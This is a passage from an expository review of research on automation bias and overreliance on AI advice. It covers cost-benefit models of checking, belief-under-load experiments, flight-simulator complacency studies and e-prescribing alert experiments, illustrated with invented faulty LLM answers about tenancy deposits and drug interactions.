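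Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, although people may weigh the options without being aware of it. A person can do the task alone, verify the system's advice or simply rely on it. Each option has a cost in effort and time, and an expected benefit. In simplified form, a reader checks an answer if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance, in her view, that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what the error would cost her, and C is the cost of checking.

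Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that the deposit answer is wrong, that a check would catch an error 80% of the time, and that a mistake would cost her £50 in delay and worry. Her expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × £50 = £2. If she values the minute it takes to read the government's page at 20p, she will check. If the only way to check is to wait half an hour for an adviser to answer the phone, and she values that time at £6, she won't. If she thought the chance of an error was 20%, the expected gain would be £8 and she would wait.

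The claim is only that people's behaviour shifts in these directions, not that anyone does this sum before reading about deposits. A heavier mental load raises C, and it can lower q, because a tired reader may open the right page and misread it. A long run of correct answers lowers p, which would explain why people become complacent about a system that usually works.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They varied mental load by changing the size of the maze, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and the form of the AI's explanation. Mental effort has to be inferred from how people behaved.

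When participants saw only the system's suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In another condition, the system also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no reliable difference in small or medium ones. This is probably because checking the path takes much less work than solving a large maze, but about as much as solving a small one.

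The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In an exploratory test with large mazes, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, and people in the large-maze condition saw only three wrong suggestions each.

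Overload could explain all of these results, because every change that reduced the effort of checking also reduced the mental capacity it required. Overload doesn't explain as easily an experiment in which 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, although the mazes were just as hard, so at least some of them must have had capacity that they weren't using for 1 cent. Under-investment also fits this result, but it doesn't explain why the size of the bonus should matter.

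In a final experiment with 76 people, the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants. Participants valued explanations more when the mazes were harder, and valued easy explanations more than difficult ones, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

A maze is a convenient test because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall. The medicines answer also gives a reason for its advice, that a week is too short to cause the problem, but a patient can't tell that the reason is false just by reading it. For the deposit answer, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted path would be a link to the sentence in the government's guidance that gives the 10-day limit. A longer justification of the 30 days would be more like the directions in words, since the tenant would have more to work through and still wouldn't know the rule.

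### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

The idea that people accept claims by default goes back to Baruch Spinoza, who thought that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that people can only reject it afterwards. He disagreed with René Descartes, who thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it.

In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2013) defends a version of Spinoza's view that people accept claims automatically and need effort only to reject them. If so, mental load should make it harder to reject claims but not to accept them. If people instead accept and reject claims through the same mental process, load should affect both. Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree, so the initial belief need not be a firm conviction, but it is generally strong enough to influence behaviour.

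The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in the early 1990s. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, showed people statements about the supposed meaning of Hopi words, such as "A tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded, and participants had to respond to it as quickly as possible. Later they had to recall whether each statement was true or false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, give the percentages they recalled correctly:

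| Statement | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 58% |
| False | 55% | 35% |

The interruption affected only the false statements, as Spinoza's view predicts.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) then tested whether load also affects decisions. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, knowing that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Strings of digits occasionally moved across the screen. To vary load, the experiment gave half of the participants the secondary task of looking for the number 5 while they read the false statements. The others saw the same digits but could ignore them. Afterwards participants proposed a prison term for each criminal and took a memory test.

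In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reports that participants without the search task proposed an average sentence of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Participants distracted by the search task proposed an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. They also remembered more false statements as true, but their memory for true statements was no worse. In another of the team's experiments, time pressure led people to use false information when they judged how much they liked a student.

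Participants in these experiments were told which statements were false, so they didn't have to detect errors the way a reader of an LLM's answer would. A closer parallel is a tenant who has heard from a friend that the 30-day limit in an LLM's answer is wrong, reads the answer while distracted, and later remembers 30 days as the rule. The results also have a simpler explanation. Most of the text was true, so a busy reader who didn't register a statement's colour had good reason to assume it was true, whether or not understanding a statement involves believing it.

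Hasson and colleagues doubted that the findings apply to all statements. Someone who learns that a tica is not a fox still knows almost nothing about what a tica is, and has little to remember except the original statement and a mental label marking it as false. By contrast, learning that someone does not own a television tells people something about that person. The researchers gave 20 students 48 statements about people and interrupted some of them with a tone that the students had to classify as high or low. The interruption made students more likely to remember a false statement as true when its falsity told them little, but made no difference when its falsity was informative.

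In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. After reading that a person thinks things turn out for the best, for example, they might see "optimist". They took 626 milliseconds on average to recognise such words when they knew the statement was true, 698 when they didn't yet know whether it was true, and 721 when they knew it was false. If people believed every statement they understood, they should have been as fast when they didn't yet know as when they knew it was true. Both experiments were small, but they directly tested what Spinoza's view predicts.

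If this distinction applies to LLM answers, the tenant is more vulnerable than the patient. Learning that the limit is not 30 days doesn't tell her what it is, so she may be left with the number 30. The patient has something to act on once he learns that he can't take both drugs as normal.

Other critics have questioned the materials and the response options. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from invented facts, such as claims about an imaginary animal called a glark. Nobody has prior knowledge they could use to reject a claim about glarks, but a pharmacist has plenty they could use to judge a claim about simvastatin. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that signs of automatic belief disappeared when people could say they were undecided. An experiment that only lets people call an LLM's answer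 "sound" or "faulty" might therefore record uncertainty as acceptance.

*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that load makes people accept false information. In its first experiment, 74 students in Brussels listened to crime reports similar to those in the 1993 experiment. One voice read the true statements and another the false ones, and the students knew which was which. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). False statements affected the students' judgements of the criminals by a similar amount with the counting task (0.48 standard deviations) and without it (0.57). The researchers calculated that 12 participants would have been enough to detect the large effect of distraction found in 1993, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why they did not find it.

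A second experiment, which used written reports almost identical to the originals, also found that false statements influenced people regardless of load. In a third, half of the statements were false and people still tended to treat false ones as true, which counts against the idea that they were assuming the more common label. Counting verbs may have been less disruptive than looking for digits, but Pantazi and colleagues' results suggest that information people know is false can sway them even when nothing distracts them.

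Pantazi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Klaus Fiedler and his team in which participants viewed the interior of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. This is closer to reading an LLM's answer, because nobody marked which statements were false. Participants later misremembered seeing things that were mentioned only in the false statements, whether or not the experimenters had distracted them while they read.

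There is good evidence that people tend to treat what they read as true, but researchers disagree about whether mental load makes this tendency stronger. It is also doubtful that understanding a statement always involves believing it.

### Headlines under time pressure

Participants in *You can't not believe everything you read* knew which statements were false, but people reading news headlines usually have to work out which are false, as readers of LLM answers do. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) used real headlines from social media to test whether deliberation makes people more accurate or just helps them defend their political views.

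In the main experiment, 1,012 people recruited online each judged whether 16 political headlines, half of them false, accurately described something that had happened. One group could take as long as they liked. The other group judged each headline twice. The first time, their mental load came from both a seven-second time limit and having to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid while they answered. The second time, they had no time limit or memory task.

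Deliberation reduced belief in false headlines. People called these headlines accurate more often in their first answers, which they gave in a rush and under load, than in their second answers, and more often than the group that had no constraints. Belief in true headlines generally didn't change, but people under load believed true headlines that went against their politics less than the unconstrained group did. Deliberation didn't make people more partisan. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, deliberation also helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

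If load makes people believe more false items without changing their belief in true ones, signal detection measures show a change in both sensitivity and criterion. Suppose load reduces the share of faulty answers a reader flags (her hits) from 70% to 50%, while the share of correct answers she flags (her false alarms) stays at 20%. Her sensitivity, d′, falls from 1.37 to 0.84, which means she is worse at telling faulty answers from correct ones. Her criterion, c, rises from 0.16 to 0.42, which means she is also more reluctant to call any answer faulty.

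Acceptance by default predicts this pattern, but overload can produce it too, because a reader who runs out of capacity may accept whatever she hasn't managed to check. People may also be weighing effort against benefit, since a time limit and a memory task make careful thought harder. But the result is harder to interpret as people choosing to think too little, because the experimenters prevented them from thinking for longer. It shows that deliberation helps when people get the chance, but not how often they take that chance when they read an answer at home.

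The seven-second limit was the average time that people in a preliminary test needed to read a headline, so slower readers may have had to answer before they had finished. Some of the effect could therefore come from incomplete reading rather than from too little working memory, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the dots. An LLM's answer is also much longer than a headline. More time may not help a tenant who doesn't know the rule unless she looks it up.

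### Easy to read, hard to check

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. Here are two ways of making the false claim in the deposit answer:

> Once the two of you agree how much you will get back, he has 30 days to return it.

> The landlord's obligation to return such portion of the deposit as the parties shall have agreed falls due 30 days after the date of the said agreement.

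The plain version has less extraneous load, so it is easier to read. But with either version, the tenant has to look up the rule to find out that the claim is wrong, and plain wording doesn't make that easier.

The tenant may not notice the difference, because people can only feel the difficulty of the steps they take. If she reads the plain version, understands it at once and stops, the task feels easy. She hasn't looked for the right page or chosen between two similar time limits, so the difficulty of those steps doesn't affect her impression of the task, or her rating if an experimenter asks how demanding it was. She may also take the ease of reading as a sign that the answer is correct, although an LLM's errors can be just as easy to read.

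The accounts lead to opposite expectations about plain wording. On the overload account, plain wording should help people find errors because it leaves more working memory for checking. On the cost-benefit account, it could lead them to miss errors if it makes an answer seem less likely to be wrong, because a lower p reduces the expected gain from checking. The maze experiments can't show which is right, because the highlighted path was both easier to read than the written directions and easier to check for errors. To test the effect of fluency alone, an experimenter would have to change the wording while keeping the claims, the length and the means of checking the same.

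### Observations that would separate the accounts

More than one account may apply to the same reader. She might skip one check because it seems like too much effort, then run out of working memory when she tries another. The observations below would still help show which account explains most of the missed errors in a particular experiment.

| Observation | Favours | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
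| Under a heavier load, people miss more errors while several measures show high effort | Overload | Under-investment |
| At the same load, people miss fewer errors when a correct answer earns them more | Cost and benefit | Overload |
| A reminder to check reduces misses, although people see the risk, the stakes and the cost of checking as before | Under-investment | Cost and benefit |
| Under load, people wrongly reject more sound answers as well as missing more errors | Overload | Acceptance by default |
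| Under load, people call more faulty answers sound even when they can choose "can't tell" | Acceptance by default | Overload |
| People miss more errors when the same claims are in plainer wording | Cost and benefit, if people also think an error less likely | Overload |

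## What did studies of automation complacency find about workload?

Since the early 1990s, human-factors researchers have given people an automated system to monitor, varied how much else they had to do, and counted the system failures that participants missed. They are best known for finding that people miss more failures when other tasks compete for their attention. That fits the overload account, but in the same experiments people also missed failures they probably had the capacity to notice.

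### Watching the automation while flying

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants manually did a tracking task (keeping a marker on a target) and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves.

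The experiment varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others.

Everyone had the same tasks, so the number of tasks can't explain this gap. People whose routine had constant reliability could probably have caught more failures by watching it more closely. A good record can't fully explain the gap either, because some people in the constant condition had a routine that was always poor. People may have less reason to keep checking a system that always behaves the same way.

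Mental load did matter in another comparison. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or variable. Constant reliability therefore impaired detection only when people also had other work. But removing the other two tasks changes more than mental load. Someone who has to keep a marker on a target has less working memory free, but she also has to look away from the display she is monitoring, and some participants may have missed failures for that reason instead.

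Automation usually fails less often in everyday use than in laboratory experiments. *Monitoring automated system single failure vigilance and task complexity effects* describes an experiment in which it failed only once per session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored, and a third did a simple visual task that required sustained attention. People with all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. They were also more likely to notice a failure in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10.

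The same decline over time appeared in the simple visual task, so it doesn't require a heavy mental load. A pharmacist who reads LLM answers for half an hour in a quiet room might also get worse at spotting errors. However, with only one failure per session, each participant provides a single hit or miss, which is far too little data to calculate their sensitivity and criterion.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They examined the effects of the system's reliability, the complexity of the monitoring, and people's trust in the system and experience with it. They also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey's earlier dissertation (2004), concludes that when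 a system is highly reliable, complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states.

Monitoring a complex system is more like checking a difficult LLM answer than doing an extra task is, because the demand comes from the checking itself. Bailey and Scerbo also found that people who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less effectively. Trust may have made them careless, or they may have kept trusting the system because they didn't notice its failures.

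Some researchers have the opposite worry, that highly automated systems leave people with so little to do that their attention shrinks or wanders. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports evidence that doesn't fit this idea. With a higher degree of automation, participants with higher workloads than others were less accurate when they had to take back manual control. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues did not find this. The newer study measured workload without varying it, so it can't show that a higher workload caused the lower accuracy. It also tested how well people took over a task, which is different from noticing a system's mistake.

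### Worse with an aid than without one

A person who misses a problem while using decision support might have missed it without the system too, so researchers need a comparison group that works without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included such a group in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and half of them flew with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions.

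The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to report (omission errors) and followed its recommendations even when their training and the other instruments contradicted it (commission errors). Aviation Today reports that their response rates were far lower than those of the volunteers who relied on the instruments alone.

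Skitka and colleagues varied whether people had an aid, not their workload. An aid that watches the instruments should, if anything, leave people with less to do. If it did, overload is a poor explanation for the extra errors. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, the researchers thought that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information or thinking it through. That is the under-investment account, or the cost-benefit account if people relied on the aid because it was usually right.

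The volunteers without an aid also had instruments that gave them the right answer and the training to read them, which many users of LLMs lack. A pharmacist with a drug reference is in a similar position, but the tenant isn't, because without the LLM she might have guessed 30 days anyway. An experiment with tenants might therefore find that even an imperfect LLM improves their decisions overall, although some of them follow its mistakes.

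### Attention, and how much checking is enough

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives more attention to those that need her and less to the one that a system seems to be handling. As long as she notices no failures, she has no sign that she is checking too little, so she may check even less. If she notices a failure, she has a reason to start watching again.

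Attention can fail in two ways. A pilot may not look at an instrument, or he may look at it without taking in that it contradicts the automation. The second failure would explain why some people follow wrong advice after viewing all the information they need to refute it. For the same reason, a log showing that a pharmacist opened a drug reference doesn't prove that she compared it with the answer.

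The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias could affect teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Placing instructions to check the answer at the top of an LLM's response may therefore have little effect, although the review's evidence came from older kinds of automation.

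The attention account predicts that people will miss more errors under a heavier mental load when the load comes from something that competes with checking. Its prediction is less definite for a person who has only one difficult answer to read, because nothing competes with checking and, if she is new to LLMs, she has not seen a run of correct answers that could lead her to check less. If she still misses errors, explaining this by inattention is circular when missing them is the only evidence that she was inattentive.

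Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection to the complacency experiments. They argued that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. To show that, researchers have to work out how often she should have checked, given her other tasks, and show that she checked less often.

Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and a pilot's other duties leave her time to glance at the gauge every 20 seconds. If faults start at random moments, she sees half of them. She would catch more if she looked more often, but she might then fly badly. If glancing every 20 seconds is the best she can do overall, she misses half of the faults without being complacent.

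The same reasoning applies to text. If a pharmacist has an hour to review 40 LLM answers and a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only 20. If she can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, she will on average check half of the faulty ones, however conscientious she is. If she instead checks five and spends the other 45 minutes on her phone, it is reasonable to call her complacent. The error count alone could be similar in both cases if those five happened to include about half of the faulty answers.

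Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens the 1993 result but does not overturn it. People whose automation varied in reliability detected more failures while doing the same tasks, so better detection was possible. But to show that the others checked too little, a researcher would also have to know whether the better monitors did worse at tracking or fuel management, and how much each task mattered. In experiments with LLM answers, the optimal amount of checking depends partly on the reward. A participant who gets the same fee whether she is right or wrong may have no reason to look anything up, even if she would do so for her own prescription.

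Alberdi et al. (2009) also think that researchers are too quick to use complacency as an explanation. They argue that many of the effects attributed to it may come from the complex ways people make decisions under uncertainty, and that a person's use of computer help depends on the case, her skills and the design of the system.

For example, suppose 10% of prescriptions contain a dangerous combination and a system flags 90% of those, with no false alarms. When the system raises no alert, the chance of a dangerous combination falls from 10% to about 1.1% (0.01 / 0.91). A doctor who relaxes when she sees no alert is being reasonable, but she will still miss some dangerous prescriptions. Whether she should check anyway depends on how serious a mistake would be and how long checking takes. It is harder to draw a conclusion when an LLM mentions no risk, because users rarely know what share of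 risks it mentions.

### What two systematic reviews found about load

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, selected 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved from several fields, with a focus on health care. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with decision support, but the systems also introduced new errors. According to a summary of the review by Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

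These findings are compatible. For example, doctors who are wrong in 20% of cases when working alone might be wrong in about 25% when given wrong advice, a 26% relative increase, and in 10% when given correct advice. If 90% of the advice is correct, they will be wrong in about 11.5% of cases overall, compared with 20% without advice.

Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias, because all three strain people's cognitive resources. They also list trust, confidence, cognitive style and experience with the task. Researchers have found or proposed each of these influences, but the list doesn't give their sizes.

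Their list of remedies includes training and making users accountable for their decisions. The inclusion of training appears to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias, though it may make the bias less common without eliminating it. Other remedies concern the system's design, such as where the advice appears on the screen, whether it comes with an up-to-date confidence level, and whether the system provides information or recommends an action.

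Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, set out to test the usual view in human factors that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. They considered 890 papers published between 1983 and 2015 and included 40, only six of them from health care. In every included study, people could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was correct. They noted whether people had several tasks and rated each task's verification complexity, or how demanding it is to check the automation's output.

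They also found automation bias in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were complex to verify. Monitoring a gauge may only require comparing a needle with a mark, but to check a diagnosis, a doctor has to relate symptoms, test results and medical history to one another and to what she knows about several diseases. Her mental load may be heavy even without a second task.

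The concept helps describe LLM answers, but it explains only part of what makes an error hard to catch. The deposit answer is simpler to check than the medicines answer, but the tenant has less reason than the patient to suspect that her answer needs checking.

Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias appears to depend on the cognitive load of a decision task, and suggest that designers might reduce the bias by reducing the load. Their evidence is indirect. They compared studies that used different tasks, so diagnosis might have produced more bias for reasons other than its complexity, such as greater uncertainty about the right answer. They rated the tasks rather than measuring how hard participants worked. They also included only studies in which errors occurred, so it is difficult to say how often people handle a complex check well. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was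 statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Lyell and colleagues ran a stronger test in their e-prescribing experiment by varying complexity within one task, and found no effect on automation bias errors. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that people are overreliant only when they have several tasks, but weaker reason to think that a heavier load causes the errors.

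### From gauges to prose

In the flight experiments, anyone who looked at the right display at the right time and knew what to look for could see a failure. Parasuraman and Riley say the factors that affect monitoring include workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its signals are. The false sentence in the deposit answer has no such signal, so the tenant can study it at length without seeing anything wrong.

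For this reason, the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do probably won't carry over to LLM answers. The tenant may accept 30 days even though she has the whole evening and no other task. The flight experiments are more useful for predicting whether people open the government's page, which is the closest equivalent to glancing at the gauge. Someone who is also cooking dinner or serving customers has a reason to put that off, just as a pilot who has to keep a marker on target has a reason not to look at the engine display. Competing tasks should therefore reduce checking of LLM answers too. It is less clear that they make people worse at judging what they have already read, because the flight experiments didn't separate the demands on working memory from the need to look elsewhere.

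A steady record of success should also reduce checking, since both the attention account and the cost-benefit account predict it. But the 20 minutes that complacency took to develop in the simulator may not apply here. A person may be complacent from the first answer after a year of satisfactory answers from an LLM, or suspicious throughout after reading about its mistakes in the news.

Differences in how often errors occur could also limit the comparison. The critical-thinking experiment by Friedman and colleagues, for instance, put errors in seven of its 15 LLM answers, while some complacency experiments contained a single failure. People who notice repeated errors in an experiment may become more watchful than they are at home, so a study with many planted errors could underestimate complacency, although frequent errors don't always prevent it.

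*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To establish its credibility, the experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The experiment varied whether the suggestions were correct, not mental load. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

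| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap arises because correct suggestions helped people, so the table overstates how much wrong ones harmed them compared with reading alone. But it shows that wrong advice had a large effect even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and it suggests that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. The task is also closer to reading an LLM's answer than monitoring a gauge is, because a radiologist can look at the whole image and still be unsure. However, the radiologists' suggestions were categories without a paragraph of reasons.

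*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the fluent, assured language of LLM answers increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* expects clinical LLMs to lead to both omission and commission errors, based on evidence from older systems. In one study it cites, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The prediction is reasonable, but this evidence may not apply fully to LLM answers, because a heart reading is a short label that a trained clinician can compare with the trace.

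The advice in an answer may matter as much as its wording. Challen and colleagues mention reports that automation bias is strongest when a system advises that a case is normal. Both invented answers are reassuring in this way. According to them, the patient can take his drugs "as normal" and the landlord still has time to pay. If the pattern holds for LLMs, people should miss more false reassurances than false alarms, even when the two are equally hard to check. An alarming answer may also lead the patient to ask his pharmacist, who can correct it, while a reassuring one gives him no reason to ask.

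Variable reliability made people more watchful in the simulator, but it is also uncertain whether it would do the same for readers of LLM answers. An LLM's reliability can vary from one question to the next, since it may be accurate about common drugs and poor on recent changes to housing law. A pilot can see that an engine display has gone wrong and start watching it more closely, but a tenant who asks ten questions and gets three wrong answers may notice none of them, and so have no reason to become more watchful.

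## What happens to missed errors when load is varied during decision support?

In the flight simulator, people with more to do may have missed failures because they were looking at another display. A doctor who uses decision support usually has the case and the advice on one screen, so a heavier load would have to affect her in some other way. Researchers have varied load in experiments with three decision-support systems, none of them an LLM: alerts in prescribing software, an AI system that estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, and an AI system that names objects in noisy pictures.

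Interruptions and more complex cases had no detectable effect on how often prescribing alerts misled medical students. A time limit made pathologists rely slightly more on the AI system, but they didn't abandon correct judgements more often. The task with the pictures was the only one where people followed far more wrong advice when it was harder.

### One prescribing experiment, three analyses

The e-prescribing experiment with 120 medical students led to three papers. Lyell and colleagues varied both the alerts (correct, wrong or none) and the mental load (simple cases, simple cases with an interruption, and complex cases). Every student prescribed for one patient in each of the nine combinations. With wrong alerts, the system missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The first paper, from 2017, gives the share of students who made each error:

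| Error and type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine: complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine: simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine: simple, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
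| Left out a particular safe medicine: complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

In simple cases, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 79% with wrong ones. Some students overrode correct alerts because the patient already took the medicine or needed treatment for the condition.

Load made little difference by comparison. When the alerts were wrong, slightly fewer students missed the dangerous medicine in complex cases than in simple ones, and interruptions changed the share who missed it by a tenth of a percentage point. Neither difference was statistically significant.

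This is weak evidence that load doesn't matter, because the complex cases were barely harder than the simple ones for students without alerts (48% missed the error, against 46%). Lyell and colleagues concede that this limited their test. The result is also imprecise. The reported counts and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 13 percentage points fewer missed errors in complex cases to about 5 points more, so complexity could still modestly increase missed errors.

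Lyell and colleagues describe another experiment, conducted by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in 2014, in which the cases differed more clearly in difficulty. General practitioners said which drugs they would prescribe in various situations. Case difficulty affected the doctors' accuracy without decision support, but not how often they made commission errors.

Complexity did have one significant effect on the students. Without alerts, 15 left out the safe medicine in the complex case, compared with 4 in the simple case. If they left it out because they thought it was dangerous, they had become worse at telling safe medicines from dangerous ones. With the whole group treated as one reader, d′ falls from about 1.9 to 1.2, almost entirely because of these false alarms. That would support the overload account, which predicts that people under load also reject more sound items. But a student with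 eight prescriptions to enter may instead have forgotten it.

The interruptions may have been too mild to have an effect. Students had plenty of time to resume, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. The interruption also appeared only if a student was viewing drug information. In the cases without alerts, 36 students never triggered it, and the researchers excluded them from that comparison. The remaining students had all at least begun to check in the interrupted case, so the comparison could understate the harm from interruptions. With wrong alerts, the researchers excluded only four students, so the exclusions can't explain the null result there.

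### Why did students who missed errors report a lower load?

The second paper, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018), examined how much load the students experienced. The third, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), summarizes the second paper's results. Students found the complex cases significantly more demanding, but those who made omission errors reported a lower load than those who didn't. There was no such difference for commission errors.

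The researchers decided which cases were complex but didn't assign students to a low load, so the finding about complexity is experimental, while the finding about omission errors is a correlation. A student may have missed the error because she made little effort, but noticing an error also creates work. Suppose two students get the same three prescriptions. One enters them and moves on, while the other sees that two of the drugs may interact, opens the reference, compares the warnings and decides which drug to leave out. The second student will probably report a higher load because she noticed the problem. Differences in knowledge could have a similar effect, since a student who doesn't know that a drug carries risks has less to think about.

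Still, the result fits the under-investment account better than the overload account. If students missed errors because they ran out of working memory, those who missed them should have reported a higher load. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also interpret the lower load as lower mental effort. If students expected the alerts to catch most problems, the cost-benefit account could explain why they made little effort.

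The two findings from 2018 are compatible. A complex case can raise everyone's load, and among people with the same case, those who try harder can still catch more errors. If students worked harder on complex cases, that could also help explain why they didn't miss more errors in them.

### Less checking, more errors

The 2019 paper used logs of when students opened the drug reference and how long they read it, leaving out the interrupted cases. Students opened the reference at least once in 65% of the remaining cases. Thirty-four students used it in every case, and eleven never did.

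When the alerts were wrong, students who had not opened the page about the dangerous medicine were more likely to prescribe it, but 46% of those who had opened the page still prescribed the medicine. Students who had not looked up the medicine in a false alert were more likely to leave it out.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely caused errors. That is plausible because the reference contained the answer, but the researchers didn't vary how much students checked. Some students may have opened a page because they already suspected the medicine, and that suspicion would then explain part of their success.

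The evidence that the alerts reduced checking is firmer, because the researchers varied the alerts. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no alerts, 27% if the alerts were wrong and 18% if they were correct. Wrong alerts also made students less likely to open the page about the dangerous medicine, while correct alerts did not. A correct alert names the medicine that needs checking, whereas a wrong one draws attention to a different medicine. An LLM's answer might misdirect a reader in the same way. The invented simvastatin answer warns about grapefruit juice, so a careful patient might look that up, find that the warning is true and stop checking.

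Students spent 34% of their time on the reference in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. Part of this fall is unavoidable, since entering eight prescriptions takes longer than entering three. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex one took 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent very roughly a minute reading the reference in either. They therefore spent about 18 seconds per medicine in a simple case and 8 seconds in a complex one.

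Students checked each medicine less in complex cases but didn't miss more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that this may be because even the simple cases were demanding enough to produce automation bias. Alternatively, students may have chosen well what to check. They were about as likely to open the page that mattered in complex cases as in simple ones, although there were more pages to choose from.

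### Pathologists under a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues also varied load, but with a time limit. Their 28 pathology experts assessed 20 images alone and then with an AI system's predictions, and half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), explains that the screen blurred the image and any AI prediction after three quarters of the time had passed. The experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so the limit restricted viewing time more than thinking time. The researchers didn't measure mental load or effort, so it isn't certain how much harder the task felt.

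Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 AI-assisted estimates (7%) in each condition. With so few cases, the data would be compatible with a difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction, even if the estimates were all independent.

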